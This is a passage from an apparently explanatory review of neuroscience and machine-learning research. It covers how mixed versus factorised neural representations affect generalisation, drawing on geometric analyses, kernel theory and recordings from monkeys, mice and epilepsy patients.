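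Mixing may also have a benefit unrelated to new rules. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, show that encoding features jointly can transmit information more reliably when individual neurons are noisy.

### Seven splits out of thirty-five

With size (large or small) as a third variable, the eight conditions of a perfectly factorised representation form the corners of a cube. A linear readout can make only seven of the 35 possible splits of these conditions into two equal groups.

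To see why, suppose a flat boundary cuts off four corners. By symmetry, its mirror image through the centre cuts off the four opposite corners. That accounts for all eight, so no corner lies between the two boundaries, and the original can move to the centre without changing the groups. A boundary through the centre separates every corner from its opposite. The cube has four pairs of opposite corners, and only eight splits separate all four pairs:

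- Three follow a single variable.
- Four follow a majority rule, such as "at least two of red, triangular and large".
- One follows parity, which depends on whether the number of these features is odd. No flat boundary can make this split, because both groups have their average at the centre.

Eight random points in the activity space of many neurons almost always span seven dimensions, and a linear readout can then make all 35 splits. The seven dimensions correspond to the three variables, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. Any assignment of "yes" and "no" to the eight conditions is a constant plus a weighted sum of these seven terms.

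The gap widens quickly as variables are added:

| Binary variables | Conditions | Equal splits | Possible on a perfect cube | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 6,435 | 52 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 300,540,195 | 941 | 0.0003% |

Shattering dimensionality partly hides this gap because it averages accuracy over splits, and a readout that can't make a split perfectly may still get most conditions right. Without noise, a perfect cube scores 0.77 if the readout is fitted by least squares, and 0.89 if it uses the best possible boundary for each split, even though the readout can't make every split.

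### Learning a task nobody anticipated

If the next task were equally likely to follow any of the 35 splits, a system with a perfect cube would have to change its representation four times out of five, while one with a generic seven-dimensional arrangement would only have to change its readout weights. As Fusi told The Transmitter, "You don't have to relearn every time you switch to a different task."

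This describes which rules a readout can learn, not how quickly it learns them. High dimensionality removes an obstacle to learning unusual rules, but learning an arbitrary rule still requires an example of every condition, as in Johnston and Fusi's randomly labelled chambers.

The count also gives every split the same weight. Real-world tasks may depend on single variables far more often than on parity, and if so, the cube's limits would matter less than they appear to from the table. The count also assumes a linear readout. A readout with its own layer of nonlinear units could compute the product of shape and colour from the square.

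### Bending the square

Bernardi and colleagues propose a compromise, in which a distorted square or cube keeps CCGP high and still lets a linear readout make every split. The bent square from the earlier examples, with activity (s, c, k·sc), shows how much distortion is useful. For noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the accuracies are:

XOR accuracy = Φ( k / σ )

shape CCGP = Φ( (1 − k²) / (σ√(1 + k²)) )

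The first formula holds because each condition is at distance k from the best XOR boundary. The second holds because a shape readout trained on red objects has weights along (1, 0, k), so the blue shapes are (1 − k²)/√(1 + k²) from its boundary. Colour has the same CCGP as shape.

| Bend k | XOR, σ = 0.5 | CCGP, σ = 0.5 | XOR, σ = 0.2 | CCGP, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 50% | 100% |
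| 0.25 | 69% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 76% | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

XOR accuracy and CCGP are equal at k = 1/√3, or about 0.58, whatever the noise. At that point both are 88 per cent for σ = 0.5 and 99.8 per cent for σ = 0.2. When noise is low, both are high over a wide range of k, which fits the "surprisingly wide range" of suitable distortions that Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations. When noise is high, any gain in XOR accuracy noticeably lowers CCGP.

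More neurons can reduce the effective noise. If a population contains n copies of the three units, each with independent noise, averaging over the copies divides σ by √n, so about six copies reduce it from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging does not remove noise that all the copies share.

The compromise gets harder with more variables. Ten binary variables have 1,013 possible interactions, and a readout trained on one pair of conditions learns a direction that combines its variable with every interaction involving that variable. If all interactions are equally strong, the balance point falls from 0.58 for two variables to about 0.20 for ten, so the noise must be almost three times smaller for the same accuracy. Supporting every yes-or-no rule over the 1,024 conditions would also take at least 1,023 neurons.

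Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the neural activity in their monkeys fit an undistorted cuboid. They simulated eight conditions at a cuboid's corners and adjusted the lengths of its sides until the simulated CCGP matched that of the recordings. In all three brain areas, the recorded activity had higher shattering dimensionality than any of the 100 simulations. The recorded activity therefore contained interactions that a readout could use, though this doesn't show that the monkeys used them.

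However, extra dimensions are not always useful. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity while CCGP fell. The paper interprets the increase as a loss of structure, like a flat ring bending out of its plane so that a boundary learned on one half no longer fits the other.

### How dimensionality varies across the cortex

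In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024), Posani, Wang and colleagues compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex, using recordings of nearly 14,000 neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The researchers defined 16 conditions by the side and contrast of the image, the side on which it was more likely to appear, and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers.

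They measured dimensionality in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, describes how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components, the orthogonal directions along which activity varies most. For variances λ1, λ2 and so on, it equals (Σλ)² / Σλ². The ratio increased from sensory to cognitive areas, and its rank correlation with a region's position in the cortical hierarchy was 0.75. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* reports a similar gradient in humans, using a different measure. The second measure in the mouse study, shattering dimensionality, was by contrast above 90 per cent in all regions.

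Both results can be true, because the bent square with k = 0.1 has a participation ratio of only 2.02, against 2 for a flat square, yet XOR can be decoded from it at low noise. An opinion article in The Transmitter makes the general point that activity can be both high-dimensional and low-dimensional, because researchers define dimensionality in different ways. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, gives the title of the 2026 *Nature* version as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, which describes the findings more precisely.

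Posani and colleagues also looked for specialised groups of neurons. Within individual regions, they found them only in primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex and one primary somatosensory region. Such groups limit dimensionality, because if neurons within each group respond identically, k groups can span at most k dimensions. But diverse responses need not involve nonlinear mixing. If the conditions form a randomly rotated cube, each neuron responds to its own linear mix of the three variables, and a linear readout can still make only seven equal splits of the conditions.

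### What mixing leaves of the case for separate subspaces

Supporters of mixing accept the geometric argument for transfer. Purely random mixing leaves CCGP at chance, so an animal relying on random mixing would have to learn the response to each new combination separately. Bernardi and colleagues' compromise depends on keeping each variable's coding direction roughly parallel across conditions.

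Proponents of this view can also accept that a brain needs fewer dimensions once it knows the rule. A single direction that encodes XOR is enough for the XOR task, and Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, report that prefrontal activity in monkeys shifts from high-dimensional to low-dimensional as the animals learn such a rule. High dimensionality would then be most useful before the animal has learned which combinations matter.

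Proponents of this view deny that perfect factorisation is enough for flexible learning, or that a brain should aim for it. They treat interactions between variables as useful for future tasks, whereas on the strictest version of the opposing view these interactions are errors in an otherwise clean code. Barrett and Miller (2026) describe a constraint on this strategy. In their account, the cortex loses detail when it compresses sensory signals into fewer dimensions, so later stages have to infer what was discarded. A readout cannot learn a rule that depends on a distinction the representation no longer contains.

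The claim that flexible learning "needs" mixed representations is also stronger than the XOR argument supports. The two groups of conditions need to be linearly separable only at the final readout, so an earlier area could hold a perfect cube if a later one computed the necessary interactions.

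## The view that the structure is unnecessary or a by-product

Even supporters of mixing rely on some separation between variables, but sceptics doubt that generalisation depends on it. In their view, later stages of processing can separate variables that one layer mixes, and broad training may explain the generalisation that others attribute to the geometry of the representations. Successful training may also produce both the geometry and the behaviour, without either causing the other.

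### What a later stage can recover

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to colour, c, and one that responds to the product of shape and colour, sc. The red triangle lies at (1, 1), the red circle at (1, −1), the blue triangle at (−1, −1) and the blue circle at (−1, 1). The triangles occupy opposite corners, so no linear readout can decode shape. A readout trained on red objects gets the shape of every blue object wrong, and the parallelism score for shape is −1. But a unit in the next layer that multiplies the two activities computes c × sc = s, which is the correct shape in all four conditions.

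Nonlinear stages of this kind are common. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that many computations in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, are nonlinear, as are most steps between layers in language-processing networks. A brain may sometimes need such a stage. According to *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, irrelevant features can eliminate neurons' average tuning to the relevant one. In the two-unit example, the second unit's average response over both colours is the same for triangles and circles.

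Taken to its extreme, this argument makes every format equally good. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that, with a complicated enough decoder, one could say the retina represents object identity. The argument therefore needs a realistic limit on what the later stage can compute.

Supporters of separate subspaces can reply that the later stage only moves the structure one layer further on, because the multiplying unit responds identically to red and blue triangles and so represents shape abstractly. If that unit counts as part of the encoder, the example is compatible with the theorem of Uselis and colleagues that linear readouts need factorised representations. The network also has to learn the multiplication, and it cannot do so from red objects alone, just as it cannot learn a nonlinear readout from the square that way.

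Linear formats also matter biologically because, as *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains, a single downstream neuron with enough inputs could extract any information that a linear decoder can. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports that linear and nonlinear decoders identified trials almost equally well from activity in individual brain regions. But this result shows only that the information is available in a linear format. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) warns that a linear decoder can extract features that no downstream neuron could read.

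Interventions would be more informative than further decoding. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) proposes testing for a double dissociation, in which disrupting one subspace impairs one computation but not another, and disrupting a second subspace does the reverse. To test transfer, an experimenter could rotate the shape direction for blue objects only, keeping shape equally decodable within each colour. If performance on new combinations held up when this was done at every layer, it would not depend on the shape directions being parallel across colours.

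### Whether broad training is enough

No training set can cover every combination of many variables, but a network may still generalise to the missing ones. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, consider families of tasks built from reusable modules. A network that memorises every task must grow exponentially with the number of modules per task. They prove that an ordinary multilayer network can approximate a general class of such families with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of available modules. As the family grows, memorisation comes to require a much larger network than the general solution, so training may find the general solution without a designer building separate variables into the network.

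Their networks generalised to held-out tasks as data and model size increased, but *COGITAO* (2025) found no noticeable gain on its visual reasoning tasks from enlarging models to 25 million parameters.

However, coverage may work by creating the structure. Redhardt and colleagues could linearly decode a task's components from the hidden activity of networks that generalised, even when the task description encoded them nonlinearly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that covering more combinations, rather than simply adding data, pushes models towards additive representations. To show that coverage is enough on its own, researchers would need a broadly trained network that handles new combinations even though no layer, including the last before the output, encodes the variables along parallel directions.

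### A common cause

Training could produce good behaviour and parallel directions together. The solution that Yang and colleagues derive for a two-layer linear network shows how. Let ν be the strength of the shape-colour interaction relative to shape, as before, with νx for the inputs and νy for the targets. By the end of training, the parallelism score for shape reaches

(1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

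If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, νy is zero and the score is 1, however strong the interaction in the inputs. The labels that define correct behaviour also determine the geometry, so finding this geometry alongside correct behaviour is weak evidence that one causes the other.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that correct behaviour alone barely constrains the geometry. Suppose a linear network receives the tetrahedron (s, c, sc) and must output shape and colour. Its hidden layer can hold (s, c, k·sc) for any k, provided the output weights ignore the third unit. The outputs are the same for every k, but the parallelism score falls as k grows, as in the bent square. Braun and colleagues also prove that a network can have low error on a second, unseen data set without its hidden layer reflecting the task. In one example, they chose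 weights that arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant without changing the function the network computed.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to nonlinear networks. Two networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function even when the patterns of similarity between their representations of inputs are nearly uncorrelated. These patterns can also be highly correlated in networks that compute different functions.

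Both papers also identify pressures that do fix the geometry. Braun and colleagues show that random noise in the weights causes error that grows with the squared size of the hidden activity and of the output weights. In the example, the squared length of the hidden activity is 2 + k², so the most robust network has k = 0. Theiss and colleagues find that choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry in nonlinear networks. So a square could emerge because it resists noise or minimises the weights, whether or not anyone tests the network on new combinations.

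However, k is irrelevant only to the existing output weights. A new shape readout trained on red objects transfers to blue ones only if k is below 1. The freedom that Braun and colleagues describe therefore does little to weaken the claim about learning new tasks. A direct test would change a trained network's hidden geometry without changing its outputs, then compare how many examples new readouts need before and after the change. Repeating this with nonlinear readouts would show how much the result depends on the learner.

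### What a fixed mixed representation can compute

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study what a system can do when only its readout learns. Their kernel models pass each input x through a fixed transformation φ, and gradient descent then trains a linear readout that starts from zero weights. Each update adds multiples of the training examples' activity to the weights, so the trained output is

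f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = φ(x) · φ(xᵢ)

The kernel K measures the similarity between two patterns of activity, and aᵢ is the learned coefficient for training example i. The response to a new input depends entirely on how similar that input is to the training examples. Very wide networks, and networks with large initial weights, behave approximately like this because their internal representations change little during training.

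Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A component is one value of one variable, such as "red". In the square, the similarity K is 2 for identical conditions, 0 for conditions that share one component and −2 for conditions that share none. In the tetrahedron, the corresponding values are 3, −1 and −1. Both meet the definition, so it covers both separated and mixed codes.

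For two components, K equals a baseline, plus a fixed amount for each shared component, plus a further amount if the whole pair matches. Grouping the training examples by what they share with the input turns the sum into

f(z1, z2) = f0 + f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2)

The last term is zero unless the training set contains that exact pair. It lets a mixed representation memorise arbitrary answers for training pairs, but the output for a new pair is only a constant plus one number for each component. With three or more components, the model can also add numbers for partial combinations it has seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this restriction conjunction-wise additivity.

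A representation sometimes needs to include partial combinations of components. In one task, a context cue determines which of two features decides the response. A linear readout cannot learn this rule from perfectly separated components. It can learn the rule from a mixed representation by assigning one number to each pairing of context with the first feature and one to each pairing of context with the second, with zero whenever the feature is irrelevant. Adding the two numbers gives the right answer for new pairs of features.

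Whether a model finds this solution depends on the training data and the geometry of its representations. In the hardest version, the training set omits every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Context alone then predicts the correct answer in two thirds of the training cases but in none of the omitted ones. Models that represent context strongly but its pairings with the features weakly rely on this shortcut and score 0 per cent on the omitted cases.

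### Addition with a mixed representation

Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task shows how far a mixed representation can generalise without any change to its geometry. The model receives two items, each with a hidden value from −4 to 4, and must output the sum of their values. It is trained on the 17 pairs that include a zero and tested on the other 64.

Let S be the share of the representation devoted to each item on its own, so that 1 − 2S is the share devoted to the exact pair. If S = 0.4, the pair's share is 0.2. During training on (3, 0), the zero contributes nothing because the values are symmetric. Gradient descent splits the target of 3 between the item and the pair in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the item receives 2 and the pair receives 1. For (0, 1), the item receives 0.67 and the pair 0.33. On the new pair (3, 1), the model can use only the item contributions, so it outputs 2 + 0.67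 = 2.67 instead of 4.

Every new sum shrinks by the same factor, an effect that Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. If the training set contains every pair in which at least one item has one of p chosen values, with an average of zero, the factor is

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

For any compositionally structured code with two components, the parallelism score is S / (1 − S), which equals m when p is 1. The theory therefore connects generalisation to both geometry and coverage:

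| Share for exact pairs | Parallelism score | m with p = 1 | m with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a parallelism score of 0.11, a noiseless model orders all the new sums correctly and gets their signs right, so clean separation is unnecessary. Broader coverage makes up for much of the mixing, but no amount of coverage helps when the score is zero, because the model is then a look-up table.

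These models also start from inputs that keep the components separate. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) puts the share for exact pairs at about 0.15 after one random layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative input. This corresponds to a parallelism score of 0.74. Supporters of separate subspaces can fairly say that such a code generalises through the additive structure it has kept.

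Mixing has an advantage when a rule has exceptions. Cheng and Lippl train models on a ranking that contains a loop, such as C > D > E > C. A purely additive code cannot store the loop because it assigns each item a single rank. A code that represents only exact pairs cannot generalise to new comparisons. Intermediate codes can store the loop and generalise, but only for some geometries and training settings.

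Lippl and Stachenfeld found the predicted shrinkage in image networks trained to add values assigned to pairs of pictures. The shrinkage was weaker when the training set was larger and when the pictures were further apart, which reduced the mixing. But their convolutional networks' internal representations changed substantially during training, and the theory did not predict the exact size of the shrinkage.

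### Where adding up fails

Suppose six items form two hidden classes, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the task is to judge whether two items belong to the same class. A learner who sees that A = B, B = C, D = E, E = F and B ≠ E should infer that A = C and D = F, but A ≠ F and D ≠ C. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this task transitive equivalence. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) notes that people may learn the links A–B and B–C and still do poorly on A–C.

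On new pairs, a kernel model with a compositionally structured representation can only add one number per item. Absorbing the constant into f1, and with positive outputs meaning "same", it would need:

- f1(A) + f2(C) > 0 and f1(D) + f2(F) > 0
- f1(A) + f2(F) < 0 and f1(D) + f2(C) < 0

The first line requires f1(A) + f1(D) + f2(C) + f2(F) to be positive, and the second requires the same sum to be negative. No values satisfy both, so the model fails whether its representation is perfectly separated or heavily mixed. Transitive ordering looks similar but is easy for these models because it only needs an additive computation. A model that learns A > B and B > C can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

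Networks that change their internal representations can solve transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with small initial weights, which encourage such changes, and found that each hidden unit developed identical weights for equivalent items. A unit that learned to respond to A with B and to B with C therefore also responded to A with C. Lippl (2025), in *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization*, describes the result as an abstract relational representation. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that networks that cannot adapt their representations need much more training to judge whether two symbols are the same than networks that can.

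The learned solution does not fit the strictest version of the separation view either. Once the network has discovered the classes, the answer is the XOR of the two items' classes, so the network must both ignore differences within a class and mix information across the two positions.

On this theory, success on an additive task does not show that an animal or network has learned an abstract representation, because a linear readout from a fixed, mixed code may be enough. Success on transitive equivalence rules out that explanation, provided the items are equally dissimilar at the start. Lippl therefore recommends non-additive tasks for testing whether representation learning matters. If it does, the activity for A, B and C should become more alike before or as the animal begins to infer that A = C, and disrupting this shared code should impair the inference but not memory for the trained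 pairs.

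## What recordings from brains show

If abstract representations help an animal generalise, they should be present when it generalises and weaker when it fails. Neuroscientists have looked for this pattern mainly in tasks where a hidden rule changes without warning. An animal that knows how such a task works can infer the change from a single unexpected outcome, and then respond correctly to images it has not yet seen under the new rule.

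### A hidden context in two monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues gave two rhesus monkeys a task of this kind. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four fractal images and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a drink, while for the other two it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. The context switched every 50 to 70 trials, which reversed the correct action for all four images and changed the reward for two of them. Context, action and reward therefore varied independently across the eight conditions.

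On the first trial after a switch, the monkeys followed the old rule and scored below chance. On the other three images, they scored above chance the first time each appeared after the switch, which shows they had inferred the new context. However, the monkeys had practised both rules well, so this did not test new combinations.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons. Of these, 629 were in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, 414 were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 were in the anterior cingulate cortex. Bernardi and colleagues measured ordinary decoding and CCGP for each of the 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two equal groups. Chance on both measures is 0.5.

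Just before an image appeared, neural activity still reflected the previous trial. A linear readout could decode most of the 35 splits in every area, but very few had a CCGP above chance. The few that did included context and reward in all three areas, and action in the two frontal areas. In the hippocampus, action was decodable but not abstract.

The geometry changed once the image appeared. For about the next second, a readout could decode context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. Dorsolateral activity after the image therefore resembled the tetrahedron, while cingulate activity before the image was closer to the square.

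The monkeys responded correctly on about 90 per cent of trials once they had inferred the context, even though dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not represent context abstractly after the image appeared. Good performance therefore does not require an abstract code in that area throughout the trial. The hippocampus, where context stayed more abstract, may have supplied one. Some mixing of context and image is also expected after the image appears, since the correct action depends on their combination.

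The recordings cannot show the geometry at the moment of decision. The planned action became decodable so soon after the image's identity that Bernardi and colleagues had too little data to measure CCGP in the interval between. The longer window they analysed includes time after the monkey had decided.

### What changes before an error

Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors, using the activity just before the image. CCGP for context was significantly lower before errors in all three areas, whereas the change in ordinary decoding was not significant. This suggests that performance is related to the format of the context signal, and not just to whether the signal is present. The size of the changes gives less support to this contrast:

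| Area | Fall in CCGP before errors | Fall in ordinary decoding before errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The ± values are standard deviations over resampled trials. In the two frontal areas, decoding fell almost as much as CCGP, but the fall in decoding was not significant because its estimates varied about three times as much. The data show that context was less abstract before errors, but they do not show that the amount of information about context stayed the same.

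As in the earlier study of monkeys memorising two objects, a lapse of attention could have weakened the signal and separately caused the errors.

### Patients who did and did not infer the context

Some people learning a new task infer a hidden context and others don't, so researchers can compare good performance with and without inference. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, made this comparison in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Courellis's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the experiment in detail.

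Seventeen patients completed 42 sessions. In each session they learned whether to press left or right for four new pictures: a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car. A correct press earned 25 or 5 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button reversed for all four pictures without a signal. The researchers excluded six sessions in which patients performed at chance on ordinary trials, which left 2,694 neurons from six brain areas, including 494 from the hippocampus.

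The researchers sorted the sessions by one behavioural test. After the context switched, the patient's first response was usually wrong. If the patient then tended to respond correctly to the next picture that had not yet appeared in the new context, the session counted as one with inference. In the other sessions, patients still did well by the end of each block, but they had to relearn each picture separately.

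A readout could not decode context from the hippocampus above chance in sessions without inference, but context was both decodable and abstract in sessions with inference. The same was true of another variable, which grouped the pictures that shared a correct button. The hippocampus was the only area in which both variables were abstract at the same time.

This comparison doesn't isolate the format of the representation, because the amount of information about context also changed. An analysis of pairs of pictures comes closer to isolating it. Decoders identified which of the two pictures the patient saw with an accuracy of 0.73 in sessions without inference and 0.76 in sessions with it, which was not a significant difference. But a decoder trained to tell the pictures apart in one context transferred significantly better to the other context in sessions with inference.

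The analysis gave a similar result for context. Within pairs of pictures, decoding accuracy for context was 0.63 without inference and 0.67 with it, again not a significant difference, while CCGP for context rose significantly. These results are the clearest sign in the patient data that inference is associated with a change in the format of the representation. The evidence is still modest, because four pictures give only six pairs, and the pairs overlap.

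The responses of individual neurons suggest how the change came about. In a session without inference, a neuron might fire more in context 1 than in context 2 for the car, but less for the fruit. Context then acts mainly through the interaction e in the earlier sum, and the neuron provides little information about context to a readout that has to work for all the pictures. Courellis scored how consistently context changed each picture-selective neuron's firing across the four pictures, from 0 for no consistency to 4 for the same direction every time. The average in the hippocampus was 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it. Because context changed firing more consistently, the directions that encoded context for different pictures became more parallel.

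By contrast, in the ventral temporal cortex, which processes the appearance of objects, 73 per cent of neurons responded to the identity of the picture, and the geometry of their coding of pictures was much the same whether or not patients inferred the context. The change in the hippocampus therefore did not happen simply because patients saw the pictures more clearly or paid them more attention.

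In the patients' sessions with inference, context could be decoded from hippocampal activity before a correct response but not before an error. Errors in these patients therefore went with a loss of information as well as a loss of parallel structure, which does not reproduce the contrast that Bernardi and colleagues reported in monkeys. The estimates are noisy because errors were rare and the analysis included neurons with as few as one error trial per condition.

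### What a few minutes of instruction changed

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient that some pictures share the same correct response and that their responses usually change together. The next session began about four minutes later on average, with new pictures. Twelve patients performed well enough on ordinary trials in both sessions for Courellis to compare them:

| Patients | Inference before instruction | Inference after instruction | Context in the hippocampus |
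|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Parallel directions in both sessions |
| 5 | No | Yes | Abstract only after instruction |
| 4 | No | No | Not decodable in either session |

The five patients who began to infer the context after hearing the instructions also developed an abstract representation of it. The proportion of their hippocampal neurons that responded to context rose from 8 to 18 per cent. The four patients who did not benefit had received the same instructions and as much practice, so neither was enough to produce an abstract representation.

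However, the experimenter did not assign patients to these groups. Those who understood the instructions may have begun both to infer the context and to represent it, without one causing the other. Inference could also lead to the representation, the reverse of the usual proposal, because a person who has worked out the context can keep it in mind, which may produce a consistent signal.

In the three patients who inferred the context from the start, the parallelism score for context was above chance in both of their sessions, but CCGP was not above chance in either. Courellis attributes the discrepancy to the small number of neurons, since measures based on single trials need more data than measures based on averages. If that is right, chance-level CCGP in a small sample is weak evidence that a representation is not abstract.

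### A rule learned from scratch

The patients learned within minutes, whereas the monkeys in the hidden-context task had finished training before the recordings began. Wójcik and colleagues recorded throughout several weeks of learning. They showed two macaques a coloured circle followed by a shape. Rewards followed an XOR rule, in which blue then a square, or green then a diamond, predicted a reward and the other two combinations predicted none.

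The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and looking away early ended the trial. As training went on, they showed what they had learned by looking away early increasingly often on unrewarded trials compared with rewarded ones.

In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. They moved the electrodes before every session to sample new cells, so they could not follow individual neurons as they changed. Instead, they divided the sessions into four stages of learning and compared the populations recorded at each stage.

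In the first stage, a readout could decode colour, shape and their XOR combination, and the neurons' selectivity looked like a random mixture of the three. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had become less accurate, as had decoding of the shape's width, which never mattered for the reward. Decoding of the XOR combination had not changed significantly. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the largest principal component rose from 47 to 58 per cent.

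CCGP for the XOR combination increased over the same period. But this combination also determined whether a reward was coming, so the increase could reflect a general signal of expected reward. To rule this out, Wójcik and colleagues ran a second experiment with two new colours, pink and khaki, in the roles of blue and green. They analysed activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward.

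At that moment, the useful variable was the context, which is the shape–reward rule that the colour signalled. At first, a neuron's context preference for the old colours did not reliably predict its preference for the new ones, but the correlation between the two rose from −0.15 in the first stage to 0.37 in the last. A decoder trained to read context from one colour pair also came to work better on the other pair, although ordinary decoding of context did not change significantly. As in the patients, the way neurons represented the information changed more than the amount of information they carried.

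The monkeys learned the new colours faster than the original ones, and were already faster in the first three sessions. Most of the alignment of context came later, so it cannot explain all of the early advantage. The XOR direction was well aligned from the first stage, but that direction again tracks the expected reward. The monkeys also had weeks of experience with the procedure by then, which could have helped them without any shared geometry.

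Dimensionality fell in the monkeys as they learned, but in the human hippocampus shattering dimensionality was higher in sessions with inference (0.62) than in those without (0.57). One likely reason is that the tasks differ in how much information they require. The monkeys only needed to know whether a reward was coming, and the rule never changed, whereas the patients had to combine the picture with a context that kept reversing. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that tasks with conflicting parts may favour high-dimensional activity. A fall in dimensionality is therefore not a general sign that an abstract representation is forming.

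### Subspaces shared between tasks

A representation can also be abstract across whole tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks that shared parts. The monkeys saw an object that varied in both shape and colour, and reported its category by looking at one of four targets:

- In the shape task, they judged the shape and looked along one diagonal of the screen.
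- In the first colour task, they judged the colour and looked along the same diagonal.
- In the second colour task, they judged the colour and looked along the other diagonal.

The first colour task combined the colour judgement of one task with the eye movements of the other. The task changed when the monkey reached 70 per cent correct, and no cue identified the new task.

The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and about 600 in four other areas. A prefrontal readout trained to classify colour in one colour task also worked in the other, even though the two tasks required different eye movements. A readout for eye-movement direction also transferred between the two tasks that used the same diagonal. The shared representation of movement appeared in all five areas. The shared representation of colour was weaker and later in three of the other areas. It was absent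 in the striatum, a region below the cortex, although colour could be decoded there.

The monkeys used these subspaces in sequence. In the first colour task, the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the strength of a later signal in the shared movement subspace, but not activity along the diagonal used in the other colour task. This result shows more than that a readout can transfer, because it links the shared subspace to what the monkey's brain did next.

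Tafazoli and colleagues also tracked how the subspaces became active after the task switched. They trained a readout to identify the task from activity before the object appeared, and used its output to measure which task the monkey believed it was doing. When a block of the shape task was followed by a block of the second colour task and then one of the first colour task, the monkeys tended to start the last block expecting the shape task. As they discovered their mistake, the accuracy of the shared colour readout rose from 64 to 69 per cent, and that of the shape readout fell from 53 to 49 per cent. The colour signal was stronger when the neural measure of belief in the colour task was higher.

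But performance could also improve without stronger engagement of the shared prefrontal subspace. When the previous task on the same diagonal had also been the first colour task, the monkeys still got better over the block, while the accuracy of the shared colour readout stayed at about 63 per cent. In these blocks, there was more colour information in the frontal eye fields, which help control gaze.

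The monkeys had trained for months before these recordings, and they were working out which familiar task applied, not learning a new one. Tafazoli and colleagues say that future work must test whether sharing subspaces helps with new tasks.

Mice show a related kind of reuse. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025), mice heard two tones separated by a delay and, after a second delay, licked if the tones matched. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a readout trained to decode the first tone during the first delay could also decode the planned response during the second, even though a tone and a planned response are different kinds of information.

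The more these two memory subspaces overlapped in the medial prefrontal cortex, the better the mice performed, but the overlap between the subspaces for the two tones was not correlated with performance. Abstraction across conditions was related to behaviour for one operation in the task but not another, so it is risky to infer a benefit from shared geometry alone.

### When a readout transfers backwards

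CCGP can also fall below chance. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. On many trials, patients chose which of two prey to pursue. The researchers trained a readout to classify whether the patient's avatar was on the left or right of the screen, then tested it on neural activity related to the position of each prey.

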